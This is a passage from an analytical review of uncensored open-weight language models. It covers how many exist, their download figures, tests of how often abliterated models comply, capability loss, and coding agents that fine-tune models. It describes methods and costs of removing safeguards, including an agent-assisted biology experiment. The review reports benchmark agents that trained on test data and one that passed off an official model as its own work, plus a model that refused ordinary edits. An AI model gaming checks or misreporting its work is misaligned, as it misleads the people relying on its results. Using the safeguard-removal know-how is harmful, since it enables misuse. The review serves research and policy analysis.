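| Stokel-Walker | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags | July 2026 | Tags | – | – |

### Why the totals do not form a trend

The three large studies don't cover the same years. 10a Labs left out everything published before January 2024, including Eric Hartford's first releases. The other two included older models if they were still online. Lin and colleagues also included unaltered base models, which 10a Labs' definition excludes.

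Joining the monthly figures would be just as misleading. Lin and colleagues found that the number of new uncensored models rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. 10a Labs reports that uploads peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, and that the output of original models almost quadrupled after Heretic's release. Putting one series after the other would wrongly suggest that growth had nearly stopped for a year.

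The figures for abliterated models also conflict. Lin and colleagues found 548 in mid-2025, fewer than the roughly 600 NPR gives for 2024. The likely reason is that Lin and colleagues classified compressed copies of abliterated models as compressed rather than abliterated, while NPR's figure probably includes copies. The tenfold increase NPR reports is evidence that the method became popular, though it looks so steep partly because abliteration only reached hobbyists in 2024.

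Stokel-Walker's count came months after 10a Labs' survey ended but is only about half as large. Uploaders choose their own tags, so counting by tag misses models that a search of names and descriptions would find. Models also disappear from Hugging Face. One account with 936 copies vanished after 10a Labs collected its data, and that loss alone would lower the survey's total by almost 8 percent if it were repeated.

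The three studies' counts are closer together when copies are left out. Lin and colleagues' total falls to about 2,950. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* has between 4,000 and 4,500, depending on how copies are identified, and 10a Labs has 4,018 originals and merges. Some of this agreement is luck, because the studies cover different years and kinds of model. Still, "a few thousand" is a better estimate than "twelve thousand" of how many different uncensored models people can choose from. Even a few thousand may be too high, since several producers often alter the same base model in much the same way.

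Each study is more reliable about growth within its own data, because its search rules stayed the same. All three found strong growth overall, though *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported a slowdown by August 2025 and linked it to a shortage of notable new base models. Heretic appeared three months later. Measuring the trend across 2025 and 2026 would require rerunning one of these searches unchanged. Sokhansanj published the code for this purpose, but a rerun would miss anything people had since deleted.

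### Why one download total is four times the other

Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which comes to about 179 million downloads across 11,598 models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, using data from ten weeks later, found 43.1 million.

Nearly half of the larger total comes from ten models, which Lin and colleagues list:

| Group | Models | Downloads | Average per model |
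|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's own releases | 3 | 42.5 million | 14.2 million |
| EleutherAI's base models | 4 | 30.1 million | 7.5 million |
| Chat models that other groups built on base models | 3 | 12.5 million | 4.2 million |
| All other models in the study | 11,588 | 94.3 million | 8,100 |

Seven of the ten are general-purpose models in the form their developers released, with no safeguards removed. Including them is consistent with Lin and colleagues' definition and makes sense in a study of cybercrime, since sellers of criminal chatbots have reportedly used one of EleutherAI's models. But most people who downloaded Mistral's model probably wanted a good small model to build on. The seven models' 72.6 million downloads, 40 percent of the total, are very weak evidence of demand for uncensored models.

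Without the ten, Lin and colleagues' total is still more than twice Sokhansanj's. A few other popular models explain much of what remains. Lin and colleagues say that 25 models had more than a million downloads each. The tenth on the list had 2.6 million, so the next 15 had between 1 million and 2.6 million each, or between 15 and 38 million together. This leaves between 56 and 79 million downloads for the other 11,573 models, an average of roughly 4,800 to 6,800 each.

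The average for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* is about 5,500, counting only the 7,771 repositories for which Hugging Face gave a figure. The two studies seem to agree fairly well once the biggest names are excluded. The comparison is slightly biased towards agreement, because Sokhansanj's average still includes that study's most popular models.

Most uncensored models get fewer than 5,500 downloads. In Lin and colleagues' data, only 8 percent had over 10,000, so the other 92 percent fell below the study's average of 15,461. One model with 20 million downloads can raise the average far above the typical figure when thousands of others have very few.

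### What counts as a download

*The ATOM Report*, a study of how widely people use open models, explains that Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. One person can therefore produce many downloads, for example by fetching the same model onto a newly rented cloud machine every evening. Bots also download models, as do the automated tests that companies run whenever a programmer changes the code.

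*The ATOM Report* warns that this inflates the figures for small models in particular. That may help explain why EleutherAI's smallest model in the top ten, with only 125 million parameters, had 5.7 million downloads. A model that small and old is a poor chatbot, but it loads quickly, so it is convenient for checking that software works.

The download figures also miss some users. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Hugging Face gave no figure for 837 of the 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, nearly 10 percent. Its figures also exclude downloads from Ollama's registry, which 43 percent of the applications in 10a Labs' survey mention. Nobody has measured the overcounting or the undercounting well enough to estimate the number of users from the 43 million downloads.

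Download counts are more useful for comparing models on the same site. Sokhansanj notes that one ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all the uncensored models in the study with known figures combined. *The ATOM Report* counted about 649 million downloads for the official Qwen and Llama models by September 2025. The uncensored total is about 7 percent of that, even with role-play models included.

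### How concentrated the downloads are

The 8,608 repositories in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* belong to 1,303 accounts. The five most downloaded accounts received 60.6 percent of the downloads, the top ten 76.8 percent and the top 20 85.8 percent. The other 1,283 accounts share about 6 million downloads, or fewer than 5,000 each on average.

The article's abstract instead attributes over 60 percent of downloads to the top 5 percent of accounts, which would be 65 accounts. This greatly understates the concentration, since 20 of those accounts have 85.8 percent of downloads. 10a Labs, citing an earlier preprint, attributes 60 percent of the *models* to the top 5 percent of producers, so it matters which version a citation of the figure relies on.

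Sokhansanj suggests that downloads are so concentrated because making reliable uncensored models takes expertise and resources, and because users prefer accounts with a good reputation. The second reason is plausible, but the largest account, with 1,593 repositories and over 9.2 million downloads, mainly converts models that other people have altered. Another leading account became known for converting both ordinary and altered models. The popularity of these accounts is better evidence that they package models well than that safeguards are hard to remove.

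Repositories are less concentrated than downloads. The same top 20 accounts hold 54 percent of repositories. 10a Labs found that ten accounts held 45 percent of the models in its survey, but that figure is probably somewhat too high because the survey collected everything from 15 prolific producers and included other people's models only if they matched a search term.

### Which base models people altered

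In 10a Labs' data, 57 percent of uncensored models derive from Western base models and 38 percent from Chinese ones. Another 1 percent come from other countries, such as the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, and the origin of the rest is unknown. The two largest families are Llama, with 52 percent of the Western group, and Qwen, with 80 percent of the Chinese group. Each accounts for about 30 percent of all the models. Google's Gemma accounts for about 10 percent and Mistral for about 9 percent.

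The two older studies give Llama a much larger share. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* assigns it 4,386 repositories, or 51 percent. Lin and colleagues found the Llama architecture in 53 percent of the models that came with a configuration file, but fewer than half of the models they studied had one. Some of the models with that architecture may also not descend from Llama, because other developers can copy the layout of Meta's network and train their own weights.

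Shares within a single study are better evidence of change. Sokhansanj compared models created before and after 1 March 2025 and found that Qwen's share rose from 16.6 to 32.1 percent and Gemma's from 4.2 to 11.9 percent. 10a Labs' data also show a shift towards Chinese models.

People who uncensor models do not seem to favor Chinese ones more than other developers do, and may use them less. *The ATOM Report* found that Chinese models were the basis for 70 percent of all new adapted models by February 2026. In 10a Labs' data, they were the basis for between 43 and 51 percent of new uncensored repositories in the quarters after mid-2025. The comparison is rough, because *The ATOM Report* leaves out repackaged copies and 10a Labs includes them.

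10a Labs also thinks availability explains the shift better than preference does. One of the most prolific producers takes 61 percent of its base models from Chinese families, but two others take 83 and 69 percent from Western ones. Gemma fits this explanation too. Its 11.9 percent share of uncensored models after March 2025 is close to the roughly 10 percent of ordinary adaptations that *The ATOM Report* attributes to it over much the same period.

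Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 percent of uncensored models. Sokhansanj suggests this may be because Phi's training for reasoning makes its safeguards harder to remove, but Phi could instead have become less popular with hobbyists. Separating the two explanations would require comparing Phi's share of uncensored models with its share of all adapted models.

These percentages refer to the company that trained the base model, so they don't show where the people who removed the safeguards live. A hobbyist in Ohio, for example, can alter Qwen, a Chinese model.

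### What the counts miss

None of these totals include models that people alter and keep private. Automated tools may have made such copies more common, since someone who can produce an uncensored model in an evening has less reason to look for one or to share the result, but website surveys can't test this.

Another gap is models hosted on other hubs. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other sites and found 3,826 of them, or 33 percent, on at least one. OpenCSG had 2,473 and ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, had 1,670. Sokhansanj thought alternative hubs mattered little, partly because the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, but regulation evidently hadn't kept these models off the site. Lin and colleagues searched only for names they already knew from Hugging Face, so they couldn't find models uploaded only to other sites.

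A smaller problem is that Hugging Face gave all its older models a creation date of 2 March 2022, as Laufer and colleagues also found. This creates an artificial spike at the start of any timeline, but it affects only 36 of Lin and colleagues' models and hardly changes the totals.

Uncensored models are a tiny part of what Hugging Face hosts. The site had more than two million models in September 2025, and each of the three large totals is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percent of that. Many of the two million generate images, recognise speech or do other things unrelated to chat, so the share among language models must be higher. Lin and colleagues' total would be 1.7 percent of the 700,000 language models on the site in June 2024, though the site certainly had more language models by the time they finished counting. Uncensored models still aren't hard to find, because most uploaders put "uncensored"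 or something similar in the name, tags or description, where anyone can search for it.

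## 2025 to 2026: whether the downloaded models work as labelled

Most counts of uncensored models rely on uploaders' descriptions. Downloading such a model saves a person the work of removing safeguards only if the description is right and the model still gives good answers. Researchers have sent harmful requests to published models several times to see whether they answer, but have rarely checked whether the answers were correct.

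### How often the models answer

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj sent 50 requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models answered 80.0 percent on average, and the unaltered ones 19.2 percent. An AI model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj revised them by hand. The test excluded well-known collections of harmful requests because makers of uncensored models may have trained on them, which could have distorted the result.

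Partial answers counted as answers. Empty or nonsensical replies counted as refusals. They made up 3.2 percent of the altered models' output, so those models actually refused only about 17 percent of requests. One of the unaltered models, made by DeepSeek, answered 39 percent of requests, which raised the average for that group. The other four averaged about 14 percent.

Some of the requests concerned political speech that Chinese rules restrict but many people elsewhere would consider harmless, and even unaltered models often answered those. Average compliance rose more sharply for harmful instructions, including help with fraud, from almost zero to more than 75 percent. It rose least for requests for biased content, so a model that answers freely on one subject may still refuse on another.

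Sokhansanj chose models from the main families and favoured large, recent ones. Among those whose names give a size, the smallest has 14 billion parameters, well above the most common size for uncensored models. Larger models weren't more compliant (one with 14 billion parameters came sixth), but the test is weak evidence about models that fit on an ordinary laptop. It does cover the usual file format, GGUF, which appears in 12 of the 20 names.

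Lin and colleagues found a somewhat smaller difference. The 84 uncensored models they tested answered 69.3 percent of 55 harmful requests on average, against 23.1 percent for 22 comparison models. They identified refusals by searching for refusal phrases, so they counted nonsense as an answer and a warning followed by the full content as a refusal. Sokhansanj's scoring did the reverse in both cases. The difference between the two studies' averages for altered models may therefore come from the scoring as much as from the models. Lin and colleagues accepted all 84 models as uncensored, so by their standard a model can deserve the label even if it seems to refuse nearly a third of harmful requests.

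Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, tested 27 models in a 2026 pilot, including two with their safeguards removed. Both were community-made versions that anyone could download from mainstream model hubs. One answered 89 percent of the terrorism-related requests and the other answered all of them. Both therefore worked as labelled, though two models are too few to represent the thousands uploaded.

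The organisation graded nearly 2,500 replies, or about 90 per model. If every model received the same number of requests, the other 25 refused about 61 percent outright, a lower share than for the unaltered models in the two earlier studies. The wording of the requests probably explains part of the difference. Each request stated a harmful purpose, claimed to be for research or gave no purpose, and changing the purpose from harm to research raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. A tester's phrasing can therefore change how safe ordinary models look, and so how much difference removing their safeguards seems to make.

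### What Anthropic found when it altered GLM-5.3

Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has tested GLM-5.3, a much more capable open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI launched in August 2026. It needs data-centre hardware to run. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests.

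According to Vonk's (2026) summary in *Open weights, no brakes*, the 64 percent came from giving the unaltered model a false cover story, and the 100 percent from an abliterated version that Anthropic made itself, with 50 attempts for each technique. The abliterated version still refused between 2 and 12 percent of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90 percent before the alteration. The two results are compatible, because a model that refuses 6 percent of the time would still comply in 50 attempts out of 50 about one time in 20. Somebody advertising this version could honestly have quoted either the 100 percent or the refusal rate.

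The alteration took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost about $4,400. Anthropic estimated that a team with previous experience would need about 600 hours and $1,200. According to Vonk, Zhipu had held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety testing and strengthen the safeguards, but other people posted modified versions online within days of the release. The refusal rates are for Anthropic's own version, and the versions posted online may work better or worse.

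Vonk also points out that Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting a cheap open competitor as dangerous. That is a reason for an outside group to repeat the test, though the results are in line with what others have found for smaller models.

### Why an answer may still be useless

A compliance rate counts a confident but made-up answer the same as a correct one. The harmfulness ratings that Lin and colleagues collected don't solve this problem, because an AI grader can rate instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work.

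Tech Against Terrorism separately graded whether a reply gave more help than an ordinary web search. Across all 27 models, 57 percent of replies were outright refusals and about a third gave real help. The remaining 10 percent or so answered without adding much, so roughly a quarter of the replies that weren't refusals were of little use. Most of these models still had their safeguards, so that fraction could be different for stripped models.

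The number of useful answers depends on three things:

useful answers = requests × share answered × share of answers that are correct

By Sokhansanj's averages, an altered model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests and an ordinary one answers about 19. If both were equally accurate, the altered model would give about four times as many correct answers. Its accuracy would have to be 76 percent lower than the ordinary model's to cancel that advantage.

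Moderate damage to an altered model therefore offers little reassurance to anyone worried about misuse. It matters more to people who mainly ask ordinary questions. The original model would have answered nearly all of those, so they gain little from the altered one and get slightly less accurate answers.

### What removal costs in ability

An independent tester compared Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B with an abliterated version that had about 216,000 downloads. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from mathematics to history, fell from 84.4 to 83.8 percent, which may be noise. The score on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, fell further, from 40.3 to 34.5 percent. That drop is equivalent to 47 of the test's 817 questions and is unlikely to be due to chance. Arditi and colleagues had reported the same pattern in the research behind abliteration.

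It isn't clear why TruthfulQA scores fall more. Some of the questions may be close to subjects that models learn to refuse, or suppressing refusal may make a model more agreeable and therefore more likely to endorse a popular mistake. The uploader described this version as a crude proof of concept, so a more careful removal might have done less damage. Abliterating the same model with the original researchers' method and rerunning both tests could show whether it does.

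Sokhansanj concluded more broadly that people can remove safeguards without making a model less capable. The evidence for this is that few of the altered models' replies failed. Errors made up 0.6 percent of replies and nonsense 2.6 percent, while the unaltered models produced neither. Sokhansanj also states that altered models perform about as well as unaltered ones on harmless tasks, but reports no test of this.

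The low failure rate and the TruthfulQA loss can both be real because they measure different kinds of failure. About 32 of the 1,000 replies from the 20 altered models were empty or garbled, which anybody would notice. A model that has become more likely to repeat a popular myth than to give the right answer still writes fluent sentences, and Sokhansanj's scoring would count a fluent wrong answer as compliance. Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, can miss problems in longer writing. In the Qwen comparison, the software only measured the probability the model assigned to each option, so a model that rambled or repeated itself when writing a full page could still have scored well.

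Anthropic's version of GLM-5.3 showed no drop on science questions, according to Vonk. A well-equipped team can apparently remove refusals from a very large model while preserving most of its scientific knowledge. The same may not be true of a hobbyist's version, and science questions may not reveal the kind of loss that showed up on TruthfulQA.

Abliteration can also change a model's judgement without making it noticeably less capable. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared the official versions of a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with abliterated versions from one prolific uploader. All four models read the same analysts' notes and predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Each model made every prediction five times, for a total of 21,600 across the four. None of the models refused, so any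 difference between the versions was a side effect of abliteration.

The abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. No version showed real skill at predicting the market, so the optimism didn't reflect better insight. The models also rated their own confidence from 0 to 1, and after abliteration Qwen's average rose by 0.109 while Gemma's fell by 0.008. Both abliterated models still followed instructions well, though Gemma named a specific price that would change its prediction 85 percent of the time, down from 95 percent.

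Stock prediction is a narrow test, and the optimism may result from one uploader's method, since both altered models came from the same uploader. If it also appears in other tasks, few users would notice. Someone using such a model to assess a business plan would need roughly 260 independent decisions from each version to detect a 12-point shift reliably.

### What a downloader would have to check

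Uploaded models differ more than their labels suggest. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that the share of harmful requests answered by altered models had a standard deviation of 11.4 percentage points, so a model that answers 69 percent is about as typical as one that answers 91 percent. With 50 requests per model, chance would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so most of the variation reflects real differences. A DeepSeek model with "Uncensored" in its name ranked in the bottom half of the altered models for compliance. Some of the most compliant models combined abliteration with further fine-tuning, but a beginner is unlikely to know that this matters.

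The obvious way to check a downloaded model is to try a few requests. Fafuła tried six sensitive requests to confirm that the uploads matched their labels, and the abliterated models refused at most one of them. Fafuła did not treat this as an estimate of how often the models refuse. A model that refuses 39 percent of requests would still answer all six about one time in 20, and a beginner who tries six requests on the same subject learns even less.

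Some uploaders publish a refusal rate. That figure depends on which requests they sent and how they counted refusals, and a downloader can rarely redo the count. Using an AI model as the judge doesn't necessarily help. Sokhansanj labelled 300 replies by hand and compared the labels with those of five AI judges. GPT-5 agreed about whether the model had complied in 99.7 percent of cases, but Llama 3.3, an open-weight model that a hobbyist might well use, agreed in only 68.3 percent. An uploader could therefore publish a badly wrong rate in good faith. (Even the GPT-5 figure rests on one person's labels, and the article doesn't mention whether Sokhansanj assigned them before seeing GPT-5's verdicts.)

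Checking for lost ability is harder because it requires running the original model under the same conditions. By checking the exact text that each model received, Fafuła found that the abliterated Gemma came with an outdated chat template, the file that sets how software formats instructions and messages for the model. The template had wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and codes, so Fafuła discarded the results and repeated the whole run with the right one. A beginner would probably have noticed nothing, or blamed the odd answers on the removal of the safeguards.

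An earlier pilot was flawed because different programs had compressed the original and the altered model. Five repeated runs gave inconsistent results in 45 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 9 percent in the later tests with uncompressed files. Fafuła attributes most of that instability to the complex prompt and aggressive 4-bit compression. Home users also mostly run compressed files, often made by someone who did not remove the safeguards. When such a model answers badly, the cause could be the base model, the removal of its safeguards, the file conversion or the template, and finding out which takes much of the skill that users were supposed to no longer need.

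Many downloaders will never look for the cause of a model's faults. Someone who wants a chatbot for explicit stories can tell within minutes whether it refuses and whether it writes well, and may not care about its TruthfulQA score. A lack of skill matters much more to someone who relies on the model for technical instructions, because checking them takes knowledge of the subject that this person may have hoped to get from the model.

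## 2025 to 2026: AI agents that run fine-tuning jobs

For years, a person whose training run crashed or whose altered model gave odd answers needed help from someone more experienced. AI models could increasingly give that help, and by the end of 2025 they could also do the fine-tuning themselves as coding agents, which write and run code over many steps with little supervision. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

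### Explaining, writing code and running the job

A chatbot can explain an error message or estimate how much memory a model needs, but the user does all the work. A coding assistant can write a script on request, but the user has to know what to ask for, run the script and report what went wrong. An agent can run the script itself, read the error, change the code and try again. The table shows who does each of the seven tasks with each kind of help.

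| Task | Chatbot that explains | Assistant that writes code | Agent that runs the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | user, with advice | user, with advice | user or agent |
| Data or method | user, with advice | user, with scripts to prepare data | user or agent |
| Altering the weights | user, with advice | user runs the assistant's script | agent |
| Checking the result | user, with advice | user runs the assistant's tests | agent, if the user trusts it |
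| Converting the file | user, with advice | user runs the assistant's script | agent |
| Running the model | user, with advice | user, with advice | agent |
| Interface | user, with advice | assistant writes most of it | agent |

An agent is probably much more useful than an assistant for altering a model's weights. Many of the Stack Overflow problems that Alam and colleagues collected, such as clashing software versions, appear only when the code runs. An assistant has to work these out from the user's description, whereas an agent gets the error directly and can test a fix. Hughes and colleagues found that unskilled cybercriminals gained less from coding assistants than from ready-made scripts, but because of this difference, their finding is weaker evidence about agents.

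### Ordinary fine-tuning through conversation

On 4 December 2025 Hugging Face, the largest model hub, published a tutorial on using an agent to fine-tune models. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) introduced a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts for the agent to follow. The user names a model and a dataset in plain English. The agent checks the dataset's format, picks a graphics processor to rent, prepares the training script and estimates the cost. If the user approves, the agent starts the job, and the finished model appears on the hub. The agent can also convert the model to GGUF, the format for programs that run models on home computers.

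The example in the tutorial trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on programming problems in about 20 minutes, for about 30 cents. A model that small makes a poor chatbot. The tutorial suggests a budget of $15 to $40 for models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. A reader pointed out in the comments that it gives a maximum of 70 billion parameters at the start but later calls the service unsuitable for models of 7 billion or more. The most common size among the uncensored models that Sokhansanj counted, 8.1 billion parameters, is just above the lower of these two limits.

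Hugging Face concluded that "what used to be a specialized skill" was now possible through conversation. That is fair for altering the weights and converting the file. But in the example the user still chose the model and the data, and an agent's check of a dataset's format doesn't show that the examples teach what the user wants. The agent in the tutorial mostly automated work that fine-tuning frameworks had already made easier.

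Anthropic offers the package as an add-on for Claude Code, and its *Hugging Face Skills* page listed 34,575 installations by May 2026. The add-on also manages datasets and helps publish research papers, so the number of people who have trained a model with it could be much lower.

### Ten hours on one graphics processor

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, March 2026) gave agents a harder assignment, which included finding their own data. For each assignment, the agent received a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one test on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on a high-end graphics processor, but no starter code. Each agent had 28 assignments, one for each pairing of four base models with seven tests, which covered subjects from mathematics to health advice.

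The untrained base models scored 7.5 percent on a weighted average of the tests. The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2 percent, while the developers' own instruction-tuned versions scored 51.1 percent. The agent therefore closed 36 percent of the gap between the base models and the developers' versions. This overstates the agent's progress a little, because base models often fail by answering in the wrong format. A few worked examples in the prompt raised their score to 18.1 percent without any training, so better formatting alone could account for about two thirds of the agent's gain.

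Agents did much better on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89 percent on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67 percent for Google's own instruction-tuned version. Rank and colleagues caution that Google was building a general-purpose model, while the agent optimised for a single test.

Removing refusals resembles the narrow case more than the broad one, because the developer has already trained the model to follow instructions and the person altering it wants to suppress one behavior. The gap between 23.2 and 51.1 percent therefore probably understates how well agents can remove safeguards. This is an inference, since none of the 28 assignments involved safeguards.

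The agents could recover from some of their own errors. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started a training job that ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent then cut the amount of data, trained again, fixed a missing file and ended with a model that scored 37.3 percent on a programming test. The AI usage cost $4.62, and ten hours on the graphics processor would have cost up to about $30. But results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5 percent on the function-calling test with a standard deviation of 40.8 points, so a user who tried once could have ended up with a very good model or a nearly useless one.

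Agents also broke the rules. An AI judge flagged 23 cases in which they had trained on the test material, and 12 of those came from 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the top scorer. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed repeatedly and then submitted the developer's official model as its own work. This matters to anyone who lets an agent check its own results. A person who asked for a model without refusals would notice within a few requests if they had received the official one, but it would be much harder to tell if the model had been trained on the questions used to check it.

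### Progress since the March scores

The scores were rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9 percent, less than half of Opus 4.6's score about six months later. In *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, a similar benchmark from Microsoft, the improvement on interactive tasks ranged from almost nothing to 78 percentage points depending on which model drove the agent, even with the same surrounding software.

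By November 2026 the most capable public models could do much longer jobs. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task that models complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. The PostTrainBench results from March are therefore almost certainly out of date.

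The models' judgement improved less. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In fine-tuning, software can easily confirm that a script ran or that a converted file loads. But working out whether an altered model has become subtly worse requires deciding what to test, which is closer to the task the models failed.

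METR also studied Anthropic's own research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's researchers are experts with enormous computing power, so a tool that doubles their pace may help a beginner more or less than it helps them.

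### A weekend experiment with a biological model

One published experiment used an agent to weaken a safeguard, though in a biological model rather than a chatbot. The model's developers had left hazardous material out of its training data so that it would be poor at predicting such material. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an April 2026 post by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, describes how Lukosiute used Claude Code to restore some of the model's ability to predict it. The work took a weekend, most of it spent waiting for training to finish, and cost about $760. The agent never refused or asked what the work was for.

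Lukosiute had no experience in biology but had worked as an AI engineer. The case is therefore some evidence that an agent can substitute for biological knowledge. It is much weaker evidence about the skill needed to alter chatbots, which is largely engineering knowledge that Lukosiute already had. The case also involved only one person, an author of the post.

The outcome was also uncertain. The model clearly improved on its training material, but the evidence was weaker on a smaller set that Lukosiute had held back. On that set, its median perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 3.60 to 3.09 (p = 0.10). If the training had no effect on new material, a difference at least this large would still appear about one time in ten, and researchers usually require one in twenty. Lukosiute stopped the training before the model had finished improving, so a longer run might have given a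 clearer result.

There was no control group. Black, an expert, had spent several weeks on similar work, but that was before another team published useful code that Lukosiute's agent could use. Some of the time saved must be due to that code, and nobody can tell how much. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge this and say a precise claim would need a formal study, though they have a strong impression that agents make such work meaningfully easier.

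It is hard to judge how much Lukosiute's background mattered. At one point the agent faced a technical problem that Lukosiute didn't understand, and encouraging it to keep trying was enough to get past the problem. At another, the agent repeated a mistake it had corrected before a restart, and wasted about eight hours of training before Lukosiute's questions led it to the cause. A beginner could have encouraged the agent but might not have known which questions to ask.

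The safeguard also differed from a chatbot's refusals because the developer had left knowledge out of the model, and restoring it means teaching the model something new. A chatbot that refuses usually has the knowledge already, so removing refusals may well be easier for an agent. Righetti and colleagues considered the altered model itself low-risk because better public models for the same purpose already existed.

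### What agents add to ready-made models

Most people who want an uncensored chatbot can download one of several thousand, or use Heretic if the model they want isn't among them, so they don't need an agent to make one. Even for new models, an agent may offer only a brief head start, since people posted altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

Agents could matter more for models that few others want, such as a specialised scientific model or one whose architecture the automated tools don't support. They could also help with models that developers have deliberately made harder to alter. Righetti and colleagues cite research in which skilled people defeated two such defences, and expect that agents may soon be able to do the same.

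An agent's ability to fix faults is probably useful to more people. The outdated chat template that Fafuła found would have puzzled most beginners, but an agent can compare an altered model's files with the developer's originals. It may still miss the problem if nobody asks it to check, because a model with the wrong template runs without an error message.

An agent can also find an existing uncensored model, install it and build an interface for it. This may be the most common use of agents in this area, because far more people download uncensored models than make them, but nobody seems to have measured it. An agent would save little effort for someone who can already install a model with one command, and more for someone who wants the model to work inside another application.

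A company that runs an agent on its own servers can see a request to alter a model and can refuse it. Downloading a model avoids this obstacle, since, as NPR points out, developers of open-weight models cannot see what people ask the models.

### Why agents rarely have clear grounds to refuse

There is little public evidence of agents refusing to remove safeguards. The best-documented restriction on AI development has a different purpose. In June 2026 Anthropic limited how much its model Claude Fable 5 would help with building frontier language models. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Anthropic's examples of restricted work, quoted in Willison (2026), include chip design and systems for the first and largest round of training. They do not include fine-tuning a small model,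 which Anthropic's own add-on for Claude Code does.

Anthropic originally applied the limits without telling users. Willison reported that the company agreed to make them visible after an outcry. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters.

A model can refuse to run a training job because of the job's purpose. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, found that Claude declined every request to train a model to report contentment in a way that suppressed that model's introspection. The purpose was explicit in those requests, but many fine-tuning requests include only a model and a dataset. The code, hardware and output files are much the same whether the user wants a legal assistant or a chatbot that never refuses.

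Even the results of training can mislead a company about a user's intent. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models that researchers had fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, or 61 percent, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. A company that treated such a rise as a sign of bad intent would have wrongly accused most of these users, whose data contained nothing harmful.

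When harmful jobs are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent ones. Suppose one fine-tuning job in 1,000 aims to remove safeguards, and a filter catches 95 percent of those jobs but also flags 2 percent of innocent ones (all invented figures). Among 100,000 jobs, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 1,998, so about 21 of every 22 flagged jobs would be innocent. Agents can also raise false alarms. *1GC-7RC* (2026) reports that during ordinary machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mistook its own working files for suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them.

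Developers also have few published tests to guide them. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews 13 collections of requests, all for malicious code. A script that fine-tunes a model isn't malware, so an agent could refuse all of these requests and still remove another model's safeguards. The review deliberately left out other kinds of test, so suitable ones may exist. Righetti and colleagues saw no sign that companies systematically check whether their agents would help modify biological models in dangerous ways. They think harmful jobs are hard but not impossible to detect, and suggest reserving the riskiest kinds of help for users whose identity the company has verified.

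Refusals by hosted agents don't stop people who run an open-weight model as the agent. The best open-weight model in the PostTrainBench results, Zhipu AI's GLM 5, scored 13.9 percent, well behind Opus 4.6. Zhipu has since released GLM-5.3, so it is uncertain how much protection that gap still provides.

### What a study of novices would need

To find out whether agents lower the skill barrier, researchers would have to recruit people who can neither program nor train models and randomly assign them to three groups. One group could use web searches and written guides, another a chatbot that only explains, and the third an agent. All three would need the same published code, hardware and time limit, which would avoid the problem with comparing Lukosiute's weekend to Black's several weeks.

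The participants shouldn't produce models that help with real harm. Righetti and colleagues mention proxy tasks as an alternative. Researchers could, for example, train a model to refuse questions about gardening and ask participants to remove that refusal. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken other refusals, the researchers would still have to keep hold of the resulting models and delete them afterwards. An agent would have little reason to refuse such a task, so the researchers would need to measure agents' refusals separately, by giving them realistic requests and stopping them before any training began.

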